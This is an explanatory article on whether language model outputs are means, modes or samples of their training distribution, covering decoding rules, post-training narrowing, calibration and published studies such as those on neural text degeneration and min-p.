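# Mean, mode or sample: what language models output and why it matters for their character

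## What happens when a language model writes a reply?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The model produces only probabilities. A separate rule uses them to choose each piece of the reply, usually by a random draw, so the same question can get different replies.

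People often describe a language model's replies loosely, as the average of the internet or the most likely answer. An average and a most likely value are different quantities, and a random draw may be neither. The difference matters to anyone who wants to give a model a character, meaning traits, values and a manner that show across many replies and situations. If an assistant gives the same opinion every time, the remedy depends on whether the cause is the text it learned from, the rule that picks its words, or the later training that made it an assistant.

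### From prompt to reply

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) follows one question, "Who wrote The Origin of Species?", through a chat system. The system first silently adds a system prompt, a text that sets the assistant's role and tone, before the user's words. It then splits the combined text into tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes. English tokens mostly correspond to words, but a twelve-word German title in the same textbook becomes 27 tokens. Each token has a number in the model's vocabulary, and the model replaces that number with a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers that a neural network can compute with.

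The network's output is one score for every token in the vocabulary. Scores can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so a formula called softmax converts them into probabilities:

probability of a token = exp(its score) ÷ the sum of exp(score) over all tokens

Jurafsky and Martin give an example in which a model with a toy vocabulary of four tokens continues the words "So long and thanks for". The tokens "all", "the", "your" and "that" get scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A list of every possible output and its probability given the prompt is called a distribution.

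The system then picks one token using a decoding rule. In plain sampling, it picks each token at random in proportion to its probability, so "all" has a 44% chance of being chosen. Other rules favour the most probable tokens more strongly, for instance by always taking the top one or by lowering the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. The system adds the chosen token to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. In the textbook's example, "the" has a probability of 0.77 after "So long and thanks for all". The process repeats until the system picks a special token that marks the end of the response.

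Apart from small numerical differences between runs, the same text produces the same probabilities, so the randomness comes from drawing a token from them. Each drawn token is added to the text, which changes the probabilities for the next one. If a reply opens with "Yes", every later token depends on that "Yes", even if "No" was almost as probable.

The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one computed given the tokens before it. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) states the rule next to the softmax formula. For a reply of m tokens it reads:

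P(t₁, t₂, …, tₘ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₘ | t₁, …, tₘ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". In the textbook's example, the probability that the text continues with "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of the subject, derives the rule exactly by repeatedly applying the identity for conditional probabilities. So a system that draws a plain sample at every step also draws whole replies in proportion to their probability.

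The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the reply gets longer. A reply of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has a probability of about four in a hundred billion billion. Even a reply built from unsurprising tokens will therefore almost never appear twice word for word, though content and manner do recur across long replies. Picking the most probable token at each step does not always produce the most probable whole reply, because a probable first token may have only improbable continuations.

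### Mean, mode and sample

To distinguish the mean, the mode and a sample, suppose that 45% of a large group of people answer a question with 10, 40% with 90 and 15% with 50. Suppose also that a model has learned these proportions exactly and that each number is a single token.

The mean is the average of the values weighted by their probabilities: 0.45 × 10 + 0.40 × 90 + 0.15 × 50 = 48. Nobody wrote 48, and the model gives it zero probability, so it never appears as a reply. The mode is the most probable output, here 10, although more than half of the people wrote something else. A sample is one output drawn at random in proportion to its probability, so it has a 40% chance of being 90.

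Only numbers have a mean. No word lies between "all" and "your" the way 48 lies between 10 and 90. To average text, someone must first turn it into numbers, for example by measuring the length of a thousand replies or scoring their positions on a political scale.

Whether the mode or a sample is the better output depends on the purpose. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (2025) distinguishes matching a distribution from giving the single best prediction, where accuracy is highest with all the probability on the mode. When the goal is to guess what the next person will write, a model that always returns 10 is right 45% of the time, and one that samples is right only 38.5% of the time (0.45² + 0.40² + 0.15²). When the goal is to stand in for a hundred respondents, a hundred samples would be a good result and a hundred 10s a poor one. The paper also distinguishes both tasks from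 estimating the probability of events in the world. The 45% for "10" describes what people write. It would be the chance that 10 is true only if the training text consisted of faithful reports that occur as often as the events themselves.

Even careful writers blur the difference between choosing the most likely word and sampling. Early in their first chapter, Jurafsky and Martin write that the model responds "with the most likely word", but when they later describe the loop, they say the chosen token may be the most probable one or a slightly less probable one. The later description is the accurate one for most systems, since large models usually use some kind of sampling. The University of Washington's 2026 lecture *Large Language Models* covers maximisation and sampling from the learned distribution under separate headings.

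### What each stage of training optimises

Training sets the numbers inside the network in stages with different objectives. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and training lowers the average penalty. In the number example, a model that predicts the correct proportions of 45%, 40% and 15% has an average penalty of 1.01 (using natural logarithms). A model that puts 90% on the most common number and 5% on each of the others has an average penalty of 1.70. The average penalty is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the correct proportions, so training discourages the model from putting too much probability on the mode.

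The result is a base model, which is trained only to predict text. *Large Language Models* treats the base model's target as the distribution of all existing text. Real training sets are narrower. Developers filter them, and Jurafsky and Martin point out that authors from the United States and other developed countries wrote a disproportionate share of the text.

A base model continues the text it receives but does not reliably answer it. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, starts with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through post-training (all the training after the base model), writes two sentences about Bush's presidency and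 stops.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example prompts paired with desired replies. The model still learns to imitate text by predicting the next token, but only the tokens of the reply count towards the training loss. It now learns from a much smaller set of text that the developers have chosen.

Preference tuning starts from judgments about which of two replies is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these judgments to train a second model, the reward model, to score any reply. They then adjust the language model so that its replies score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the pairs directly, without a separate reward model. Lambert explains that SFT corrects the model token by token, whereas RLHF works on whole replies and also shows the model what to avoid.

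Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a program, rather than judgments of taste, to score what the model writes. For example, the model writes a solution to a mathematics problem, the program checks it, and training makes rewarded solutions more probable. A correct answer is rewarded even if people rarely write it.

The order of the stages varies. *Represented but misread* (2026) gives the published sequences for two open models. OLMo 2 went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning, while Apertus 1.5 went through SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a recipe in which a larger "teacher" model supplies token-by-token targets in one stage, and a later reinforcement learning stage includes RLHF.

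The most useful models for research on variety are those whose developers publish a copy after each training stage. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released every checkpoint of a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, including a version trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares 13 of these checkpoints. However, the late part of Olmo 3's base training deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning, so its base model has already been trained on the kind of text used in post-training.

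### Three reasons for the same answer

An assistant gets the number question many times, each time in a new conversation, and always answers 10. At least three things could explain this.

It may be sampling from what it learned. If nearly all the relevant training text came from people who write 10, the base model gives 10 a probability of, say, 98%, and a plain sample reproduces that text faithfully. The fault, if there is one, lies in the choice of text. (A short run can also mislead. At a probability of 45%, three draws in a row will all be 10 about 9% of the time, though ten in a row will happen only about three times in ten thousand.)

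Another possible cause is mode-seeking decoding, which is any decoding rule that favours the most probable text over a plain sample. The model's probabilities are still 45%, 40% and 15%, but the rule always selects the 45% answer, so users never see the other two, which together have 55% of the probability.

The remaining candidate is narrowing through post-training, which makes a model's outputs to the same prompt less varied. Researchers often call this "mode collapse" or "diversity collapse". In this case, the base model had the proportions right, and later training moved nearly all the probability to 10. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) reported a shift of this general kind, in which RLHF models concentrated probability on a smaller set of text. Despite the name "mode collapse", narrowing need not end at the base model's mode. If the people who judged replies preferred 90, the tuned model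 could return 90 every time, whereas a search for the base model's most probable answer would never return it.

The table gives the percentages for 10, 90 and 50 that an investigator would find in each case.

| Cause of the constant "10" | Probabilities in the assistant | Replies under a plain sample | Probabilities in its base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling from a learned distribution | 98, 1, 1 | almost always 10 | 98, 1, 1 |
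| Mode-seeking decoding | 45, 40, 15 | 10, 90 and 50 in those shares | 45, 40, 15 |
| Narrowing through post-training | 98, 1, 1 | almost always 10 | 45, 40, 15 |

Checking the assistant's probabilities or switching to plain sampling shows whether the decoding rule is responsible. Distinguishing narrowing from lopsided training text requires giving the same prompt to the base model.

In *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023) used two of these checks. They asked models for numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 and, without sampling, read off the probability of every candidate from 0.00 to 0.99. They also compared LLaMA-7B with its instruction-tuned version, Alpaca-7B, and found the tuned model further from an even spread. A result from one pair of small models is weak evidence about today's assistants, but the same procedure can be applied to newer models. When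 the models instead wrote lists of numbers, the lists were generally worse. They reflected more than the model's distribution, because each number depended on the ones before it and the software's default settings favoured probable tokens. Asking a repeated question in a fresh conversation each time avoids the first of these influences.

Researchers can't always see a model's probabilities. Renda and colleagues could not read GPT-4's because OpenAI did not supply them. The online post *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* was based on partial access to OpenAI models, so it could only put bounds on how widely their probabilities spread over the numbers from 0 to 100. In its comparison on four prompts, the base model's probabilities were not consistently more spread out than the other models'. This is a reason to measure narrowing case by case before blaming post-training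 for a repetitive answer.

An investigator who can see only the replies can estimate their probabilities by counting them. A hundred fresh replies are enough to measure a share of 45% to within about ten percentage points. If the provider allows it, raising the temperature gives another hint of how concentrated the probabilities are. At a temperature of 2, probabilities of 45%, 40% and 15% flatten to about 40%, 37% and 23%, while 98%, 1% and 1% become 83%, 8% and 8%. The essay *mode collapse* argues that the temperature setting is useless in tuned models because their output is the same at every temperature. By this arithmetic, that is true only when the probabilities are far more concentrated than 98%, 1% and 1%.

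Training and temperature can also combine to favour one answer. A tuned model that gives 10 a probability of 70%, 90 a probability of 25% and 50 a probability of 5% will return 10 about 88% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, partly because of its training and partly because of the temperature. An investigator needs the base model to separate the two effects, but developers do not always release it. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B, a widely used open-weight model, was released without its base model.

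## Is the output an average of the training text?

Popular explanations of language models often describe the output as an average of the training text. *Large Language Models Are Designed to Be Average*, a post on Atomic Object's company blog, says that a model's story is the average of all the stories in its training data, weighted by their similarity to the prompt. The post calls this "mathematically inevitable", because training lowers the average error over a large body of text. The blog Still Water gives a more careful version, noting that a mean can fall in the empty space between real data, just as a horseshoe's centre of gravity lies outside the metal. It argues that chatbots give wrong answers to questions where little data lies near the mean.

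Training lowers the average penalty. Whether the output is also an average depends on how the penalty works.

### Squared error and log loss

Take the number question again, where 45% of people write 10, 40% write 90 and 15% write 50. Suppose a program has to return a single number a, and its penalty is the squared distance between a and the number Y that the next person writes. With μ for the mean of Y, the average penalty splits into two parts:

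average of (Y − a)² = variance of Y + (a − μ)²

The variance does not depend on a, so the penalty is lowest when a equals μ. Here μ is 48, which gives an average penalty of 1,356, compared with 2,800 for an answer of 10. A program trained this way returns a number that nobody writes, and the horseshoe describes it well.

A language model returns a whole list of probabilities instead of one number, and its pretraining penalty is a negative logarithm. Write p for the true probabilities and q for the model's. The average penalty, or log loss, is

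L(q) = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

To find the best q, compare its penalty with the penalty for getting the probabilities exactly right:

L(q) − L(p) = −Σ pᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ)

The logarithm of a number x is never more than x − 1, and the two are equal only when x is 1. Summing over the outputs that people actually write gives

Σ pᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ) ≤ Σ pᵢ (qᵢ / pᵢ − 1) = Σ qᵢ − Σ pᵢ ≤ 0

So L(q) is never below L(p), and it equals L(p) only when q and p are the same. The difference, L(q) − L(p), is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The same argument applies separately to each text that might precede the next token. A model that reached the minimum would have the correct distribution for each context, so its distribution after a line of a sonnet would differ from its distribution after a line of a tax form.

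| Penalty | What minimises it | In the number example |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | the mean | 48 |
| One point for each wrong answer | the mode | 10 |
| Negative log probability | the whole distribution | 45%, 40%, 15% |

Real models don't reach the minimum loss, because both the network and the training text are finite. A real model may well give 48 a little probability by mistake, but log loss doesn't reward this.

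A language model adds and averages lists of numbers internally, but at the end it gives every token its own score. "Yes" and "no" can both score highly while "perhaps" scores low. Still Water defends the averaging claim by describing a model that gathers possible answers near the average of the query and then picks randomly from the nearest ones, but language models don't generate text this way.

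### An average over possible authors

Averaging does enter in another way. A model usually cannot tell from a prompt who is writing, so its next-token probabilities have to cover every kind of author who might be:

P(next token | text) = Σ P(author type | text) × P(next token | author type, text)

This is a weighted average of probabilities, not of texts. In *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, Wagner and Abend write a similar sum over the rules a speaker might use to pick an answer.

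Suppose there are two equally likely types of author. One says "yes" to any question 90% of the time, the other 10%. The probability that the first answer is "yes" is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If the system draws a "yes", that word is nine times as likely to have come from the first type as from the second. The weights on the two types therefore become 0.9 and 0.1, and the probability that the next answer is "yes" rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

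| "Yes" answers so far | Weight on the author who mostly says "yes" | Probability that the next answer is "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.90 |

The sampled text therefore comes to resemble one author's writing. Over ten questions, about 93% of texts contain at least eight "yes" answers or at least eight "no" answers. Only about 0.15% contain exactly five of each, compared with 25% if a fair coin decided every answer. The average number of "yes" answers over many texts is still five, so in this example the model almost never writes the average text.

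No author is fixed before the first draw, and a "no" right after the first "yes" would return both weights to 0.5. Each new conversation also starts at 0.5, so two users who ask the same questions can get answers from different authors. Unlike the example, real text includes arguments, interviews and quotations, and a sample can change speakers wherever such text would.

Wagner and Abend use the same framework to show how developers and users can shift the weights. By Bayes' rule, the weight on a way of answering after the prompt is proportional to its weight before the prompt times the probability of the prompt given that way of answering. On their account, RLHF changes the starting weights, and SFT changes the weights that follow an instruction. Example answers in the prompt also shift the weights, without any training. In the yes-and-no case, a user who puts one "yes" into the prompt raises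 the probability of another "yes" to 0.82, the same as if the model had generated the word itself.

### Texts, events and best answers

Wagner and Abend use a biased coin to show that matching what people write, reporting how often something happens and making the best single prediction can require three different probabilities. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time. When a model continues a story about a toss, its probability of "heads" should match how often writers use "heads" in such stories. That could be well over 60%, because "heads" is the more common word in text, and Wagner and Abend cite evidence that models favour it even when the prompt specifies a fair coin. If a user asks for the chance of heads, the model should answer 60%. If the user asks for a prediction, the model should answer "heads" every time, which means giving it a probability of 100%.

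How often text mentions something can differ greatly from how often it occurs. Wagner and Abend cite earlier work that found language models were biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

Wagner and Abend imagine a population in which 80% say the Earth is round, 10% say it is flat and 10% are unsure. A model that sampled from these views would argue for a flat Earth in about one conversation in ten, possibly with complete confidence. Wagner and Abend prefer a reply that says what most people believe, what the evidence supports and that a minority disagrees. This reply describes the distribution of views but is neither a sample from it nor an average of it.

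The wording of a prompt can change which of these quantities is appropriate. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", the probability of "are" should match its frequency in text. If the prompt instead asks which word is most likely to come next, a sensible person would always name the most frequent word, so that word's probability should be close to 1. Wagner and Abend conclude that a concentrated distribution after a question may faithfully reflect how people answer questions. This possibility is a good reason to use identical wording when comparing a base model with an assistant. It explains less well the cases where both get the same prompt and only the assistant repeats itself.

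Wagner and Abend consider asking a model outright the most suitable way to get the probability of an event from it, although the answers can still be biased. Tuned models can describe a distribution correctly but fail to sample from it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces this gap to post-training and finds it in the token scores themselves. An assistant might thus report the 45%, 40% and 15% correctly and still answer 10 in every new conversation.

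### Answers that lean towards an ideal

Psychologists have found that when people say the first number that comes to mind, it reflects both what is common and what they consider good. In *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models do the same. They asked GPT-4 three questions about each of 500 concepts, in separate conversations. For television, for example, they asked for the average number of hours a person watches in a day, the ideal number, and simply the number of hours a person watches. They asked each question ten times at a temperature of 0.8.

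The prompts failed for 10 concepts, and for 46 the average and the ideal were the same. In 304 of the remaining 444 (68%), the plain answer fell on the ideal side of the model's stated average, compared with about half expected by chance.

This count can mislead because it records only the direction of the difference. In an earlier version of the study, *Exploring Value Biases* (2024), GPT-4 was asked for the first number that came to mind and put a day's calories at 3.7 on average. This absurd answer counted as a lean towards the ideal because GPT-4's ideal (2,000) was below its average (2,400). The later version dropped the first-number wording for the 500 concepts. Skewed quantities can also mislead. A few people who send hundreds of messages a day pull the mean above what most people send, so an ordinary answer will often fall below the mean. If the ideal is also below the mean, that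 answer counts as a lean towards the ideal.

An experiment with an invented hobby, "glubbing", avoids most of this. Sivaprasad and colleagues gave GPT-4 a hundred people's weekly hours of glubbing, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 45. One prompt called glubbing healthy and gave higher numbers better grades, another did the reverse, and a control had no grades. GPT-4 reported an average within 0.1 of 45 in every condition. When asked for the first number that came to mind, it gave an average of 46.7 when more was better, 36.5 when less was better and 44.95 in the control. These answers shifted towards the numbers with better grades, but the downward shift was about five times as large as the upward one, and the experiment doesn't explain why.

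Base models also lean towards the ideal, so post-training is not the only source of the lean. Across five pairs of Llama models, the base versions gave answers on the ideal side 54% to 73% of the time, and the tuned versions 61% to 78%. The tuned version scored higher in every pair, by 3 to 11 percentage points. Sivaprasad and colleagues do not settle where the lean comes from. Much of what people write about sleep, sugar or exercise may be advice, in which case even a faithful sample of the text would lean towards what people recommend.

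The lean toward the ideal could do harm where a user needs the plain statistic. When GPT-4 played a doctor and estimated recovery times for 35 sets of symptoms, 26 of its estimates fell on the ideal side of its own stated average. The ideal was the shorter time in 30 of the 35 cases, so its estimates tended to be shorter than its stated averages. Users also can't assume that the model's ideals match their own. Sivaprasad and colleagues compared the size of the lean across concepts in models and in people, and found a correlation of −0.02.

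Essays that assistants have edited also move away from the human average. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had language models revise human essays collected in 2021, in line with experts' feedback. They turned each essay into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and plotted the lists in two dimensions. The revised essays moved together in one direction, into a region where no human essay lay. If the models had pulled each essay towards an average of human writing, the revisions would have gathered in the middle of the human essays. The shifts were large even when the models were told to make minimal edits, while human revisions were smaller and went in more varied directions. A two-dimensional plot discards a lot of detail, and the comparison didn't include base models, so it can't separate the effect of post-training from that of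 the original training text.

### When an answer's frequency matches its accuracy

If a base model's probabilities follow the text, the spread of its answers should also indicate how likely they are to be right. Suppose a model answers a trivia question 50 times and gives "Paris" 35 times, a share of 70%. The model is calibrated if its most frequent answer is correct for about 70% of the questions where that answer has a 70% share, and the same holds for every other share.

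*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested this in more than 650 evaluations, on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). The questions came from four datasets, two of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. Each prompt included five worked examples, and the researchers drew 50 replies per question at a temperature of 1. They grouped the replies by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer.

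Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered immediately, in a word or a sentence. Size made little difference, even below a billion parameters. Many of the tuned models were not calibrated. These were typically overconfident, meaning that their most common answer came up more often than it was right.

Base models may be so well calibrated because they are trained to minimize log loss. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 70% on a group of questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. If the model lowered the 70% to 60% and raised the other answers in proportion, the part of its average loss that depends on the split between the top answer and the rest would fall from 0.696 to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind can reduce its loss. They assume that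 pretraining finds such adjustments, and they have partial theoretical support for this assumption.

To make the adjustment, the model has to start changing probabilities at the first token, before it has written an answer. It must therefore predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training a small add-on to make that prediction for Qwen2.5 base models on school mathematics. Where the add-on succeeded, the model also tended to be well calibrated. A model that reasons step by step can't make this prediction, because its final answer depends on working that it hasn't yet done. Base models that reasoned through the school problems were underconfident. Their most frequent answer was almost always right, but they gave it well under 100% of the time.

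The researchers compared three versions of Mistral-7B to see which stage of training worsens calibration. The base version and the version with only SFT were better calibrated than the version that also had DPO, which was badly calibrated. This fits the explanation, since SFT keeps the log loss and DPO replaces it. But these three versions come from a single family of models, and the wider comparison of base and tuned models does not separate the training stages.

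Wagner and Abend argue that nobody should expect calibration from a system whose job is to give correct answers, because it should give its best answer every time, however unsure it is. The measurements are compatible with this argument. Log loss penalises a base model for overstating the probability of its top answer, whereas a reward for correct answers favours giving that answer every time. So 50 identical replies from an assistant are weaker evidence that the answer is correct than 50 identical replies from a calibrated base model.

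Calibration in base models also depends on the questions. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect base models to be calibrated on TruthfulQA, whose questions are built around common misconceptions. If many writers repeat the same mistake, a model that closely matches their text can be confidently wrong.

### What is left of the claim

Language models do give common material more probability. Still Water observes that thousands of web pages offer button-down shirts and chinos, so a request for fashion advice is likely to return them. That is correct, but the cause is frequency rather than averaging. A kilt and a pair of chinos can't be averaged into an outfit, and plain sampling would still suggest the kilt occasionally, roughly as often as people write about it.

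Samples can also reproduce an average as a group. If someone scores texts on a political scale, a thousand plain samples from a perfectly matched model will have about the same mean score as the human texts it learned from. Every individual sample can still be far from that mean, as can every human text.

Atomic Object's claim that ordinary content dilutes the exceptional is better supported. Training lowers the average penalty over all the text, so mistakes on rare material add little to it. If one kind of prompt makes up 1% of the training text and another 0.01%, lowering the penalty by 0.01 on the common kind reduces the average as much as lowering it by 1 on the rare kind. A network with limited capacity will therefore tend to fit the common kind more closely. The model also has fewer examples of rare material to learn from. If 1% of the people who write about a topic hold a certain view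 and the training data contain 50 texts on the topic, the chance that none of them expresses the view is about 60%.

A prompt can overcome an author type's low starting probability more easily than it can overcome the model's poor learning of that type. If the type starts with a weight of 1%, and the prompt contains wording that is 50 times as likely to come from that type as from anyone else, the type's weight rises to about 34%. The replies will still be only as good as the model's knowledge of how such authors write.

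## What happens when the most probable text is chosen instead?

The examples so far have mostly assumed plain sampling. Mode-seeking decoding rules can change a model's replies a great deal without changing the network.

### The decoding rules

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. There is no draw, so the same prompt normally leads to the same reply.

Beam search extends several unfinished texts at once. With a beam size of 10, it extends each of ten texts with each possible next token, computes the probability of each result and keeps the ten most probable. It stops when the most probable text it has kept reaches the end marker. Beam search with a beam size of 1 is the same as greedy decoding.

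Temperature, written T, keeps the draw but changes the odds. The system divides every score by T before it applies softmax:

probability of a token at temperature T = exp(its score ÷ T) ÷ the sum of exp(score ÷ T) over all tokens

Sampling at temperature T means raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5 the power is 2, so probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which rescale to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. A temperature of 1 gives plain sampling. As the temperature approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

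Top-k, top-p and min-p remove improbable tokens, rescale the remaining probabilities and sample from them. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps tokens in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches p. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. With a min-p of 0.1 and a top token at 0.30, it keeps every token with a probability of at least 0.03.

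The table gives the number of tokens that survive when the model is nearly certain of the next token and when it is not.

| Rule | From 0.90, 0.06, 0.03, 0.01 | From 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k with k = 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Top-p with p = 0.9 | 1 | 4 |
| Min-p of 0.1 | 1 | 5 |

### Probable text and typical text

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable text even when the reply is only two tokens long. Suppose the first token is A with a probability of 0.6 or B with a probability of 0.4. After A, each of four possible second tokens has a probability of 0.25. After B, one second token has a probability of 0.9 and another has 0.1. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a text with a probability of 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. The most probable text starts with B and has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. A beam search of size 2 finds it because it keeps both first tokens and compares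 the probabilities of the two-token texts.

Even a perfect search for the most probable text can return something odd. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads. Someone who saw only this sequence, the mode, would conclude that the coin never lands tails. The mode is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails, but there are more than 10²⁸ of those sequences and only one with 100 heads. The probability of getting 100 heads is therefore less than one in 10²², while about 97% of runs contain between 50 and 70 heads. Information theorists call these sequences typical.

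The same thing happens in text when a writer has a habit that shows up only some of the time. If each paragraph a columnist writes has a 40% chance of containing a joke, independently of the others, each is more likely not to have one, so the most probable column contains no jokes.

### Searching for the mode

Machine translation provided the first direct look at the mode of a neural text model. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found the single most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. Adding a token can only lower a text's probability, so their program could drop any unfinished translation once its probability fell below that of the best finished one. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, meaning that the model stopped before writing a word. On BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a human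 translation, exact search scored 2.1, while beam search with a beam of 10 scored 30.3. Beam search missed the mode for 57.7% of the sentences, and those misses kept its translations usable. A larger and better model still had an empty mode for about a quarter of the sentences.

Length explains much of this. If each of the 30 tokens in a good translation has a probability of 0.8, the whole translation has a probability of about 0.12%. If the model also gives a 0.2% probability to stopping immediately, an empty translation is more probable than the good one. Stahlberg and Byrne found that the mode was empty for almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens. When they ruled out very short translations, the search tended to return translations just above the minimum length.

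Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model, but Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, put much of the blame on the decision to output the mode. They trained systems to translate between English and each of German, Sinhala and Nepali, and drew 1,000 plain samples for each sentence. On held-out sentences like those in training, the distinct translations among the samples covered 16% to 58% of the probability on average, depending on the language pair. On the separate test sets for Sinhala and Nepali, they covered less than 1%. Empty translations appeared for 3% to 33% of the sentences, but only about once in 1,000 draws for each of those sentences. The samples matched human translations fairly well in length and word use, whereas beam search output differed more from them and was usually shorter.

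Both diagnoses are sound. A human translator never submits an empty translation, so even a 0.1% chance of one is an error in the model. An error that small hardly matters when sampling, but it can determine the result of a search for the most probable text. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees that the mode is unsuitable, but it looks for what makes modes bad instead of relying on their low probability as the argument. That seems right, since every long text has a low probability, including the good ones.

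Single samples were not the best translations either. On the test sets, they averaged 22.4 on METEOR, another measure of similarity to a human translation, against 28.6 for beam search. Eikema and Aziz then tried minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws 30 samples and outputs the one most similar, on average, to the others. It scored 28.8. This is one of the special senses in which text can have something like a mean, although the output is still one of the samples. An empty translation resembles none of the others, so it isn't chosen.

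In open-ended writing, the mode fails differently. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues had GPT-2 Large, a 762-million-parameter base model from OpenAI, continue the openings of web documents. They generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens and counted those that ended with a phrase repeated at least three times. They also computed perplexity, the exponential of the average penalty per token. A perplexity of 12 means the text is as hard to predict as an even choice among 12 tokens.

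| Text | Ends in a loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.28% | 12.4 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.5 |
| Beam search, size 16 | 28.94% | 1.5 |
| Plain sampling | 0.22% | 22.7 |
| Top-p of 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.1 |

Each repetition of a phrase raised the probability of the next one, so a greedy decoder that entered a loop tended to stay in it. Human writing almost never stays this predictable for long. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this is because people avoid stating the obvious. If so, the most probable text would not read like a person's even with a better model.

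Plain sampling had the opposite problem and produced text that was less probable than human text. If GPT-2 had matched the distribution of human text, its samples would have had the same perplexity on average, so the gap between 22.7 for the samples and 12.4 for human text reflects errors in the model. Holtzman and colleagues trace it to the tail, the tens of thousands of tokens that each have a tiny probability but together have too much. If the tail wrongly receives 1% at every step, only 13% of 200-token passages avoid it, and one misplaced word can spoil the rest of the passage. Cutting off the tail with top-p brought the perplexity close to the human figure. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) later gave truncation a theoretical basis. It proved that dropping tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining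 token is possible in real text. A little truncation can therefore bring a flawed model's output closer to the text it learned from than plain sampling does.

### The dispute over min-p

The usual top-p settings were less reliable at high temperatures, which make all the unlikely tokens more probable. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced min-p as a remedy and reported better quality and variety than top-p, especially at high temperatures. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Mistral 7B scored as follows.

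| Temperature | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 36.1% | 35.2% |
| 1.0 | 27.7% | 30.9% |
| 1.5 | 0.7% | 18.4% |
| 3.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Accuracy clearly falls more slowly with min-p than with top-p as the temperature rises. But both rules did best at a temperature of 0.7, where they were about equal, so someone who wants correct answers gains nothing by raising the temperature and using min-p to limit the errors. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, accuracy at a temperature of 3 was 24.6% with min-p and 0.5% with top-p, but guessing among the four options would score about 25%.

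Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reexamined the original data and found that the study of human readers had left out the scores for plain temperature sampling, a third of the total. With these included, min-p significantly outperformed another rule in 1 of 12 comparisons after correction for the number of tests. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested nine models on GSM8K, each in a base and a tuned version, at 31 temperatures. When every rule got the same amount of tuning, min-p had no consistent advantage. In Nguyen and colleagues' second study with readers, min-p led mainly under settings where all the rules scored worse than they did elsewhere.

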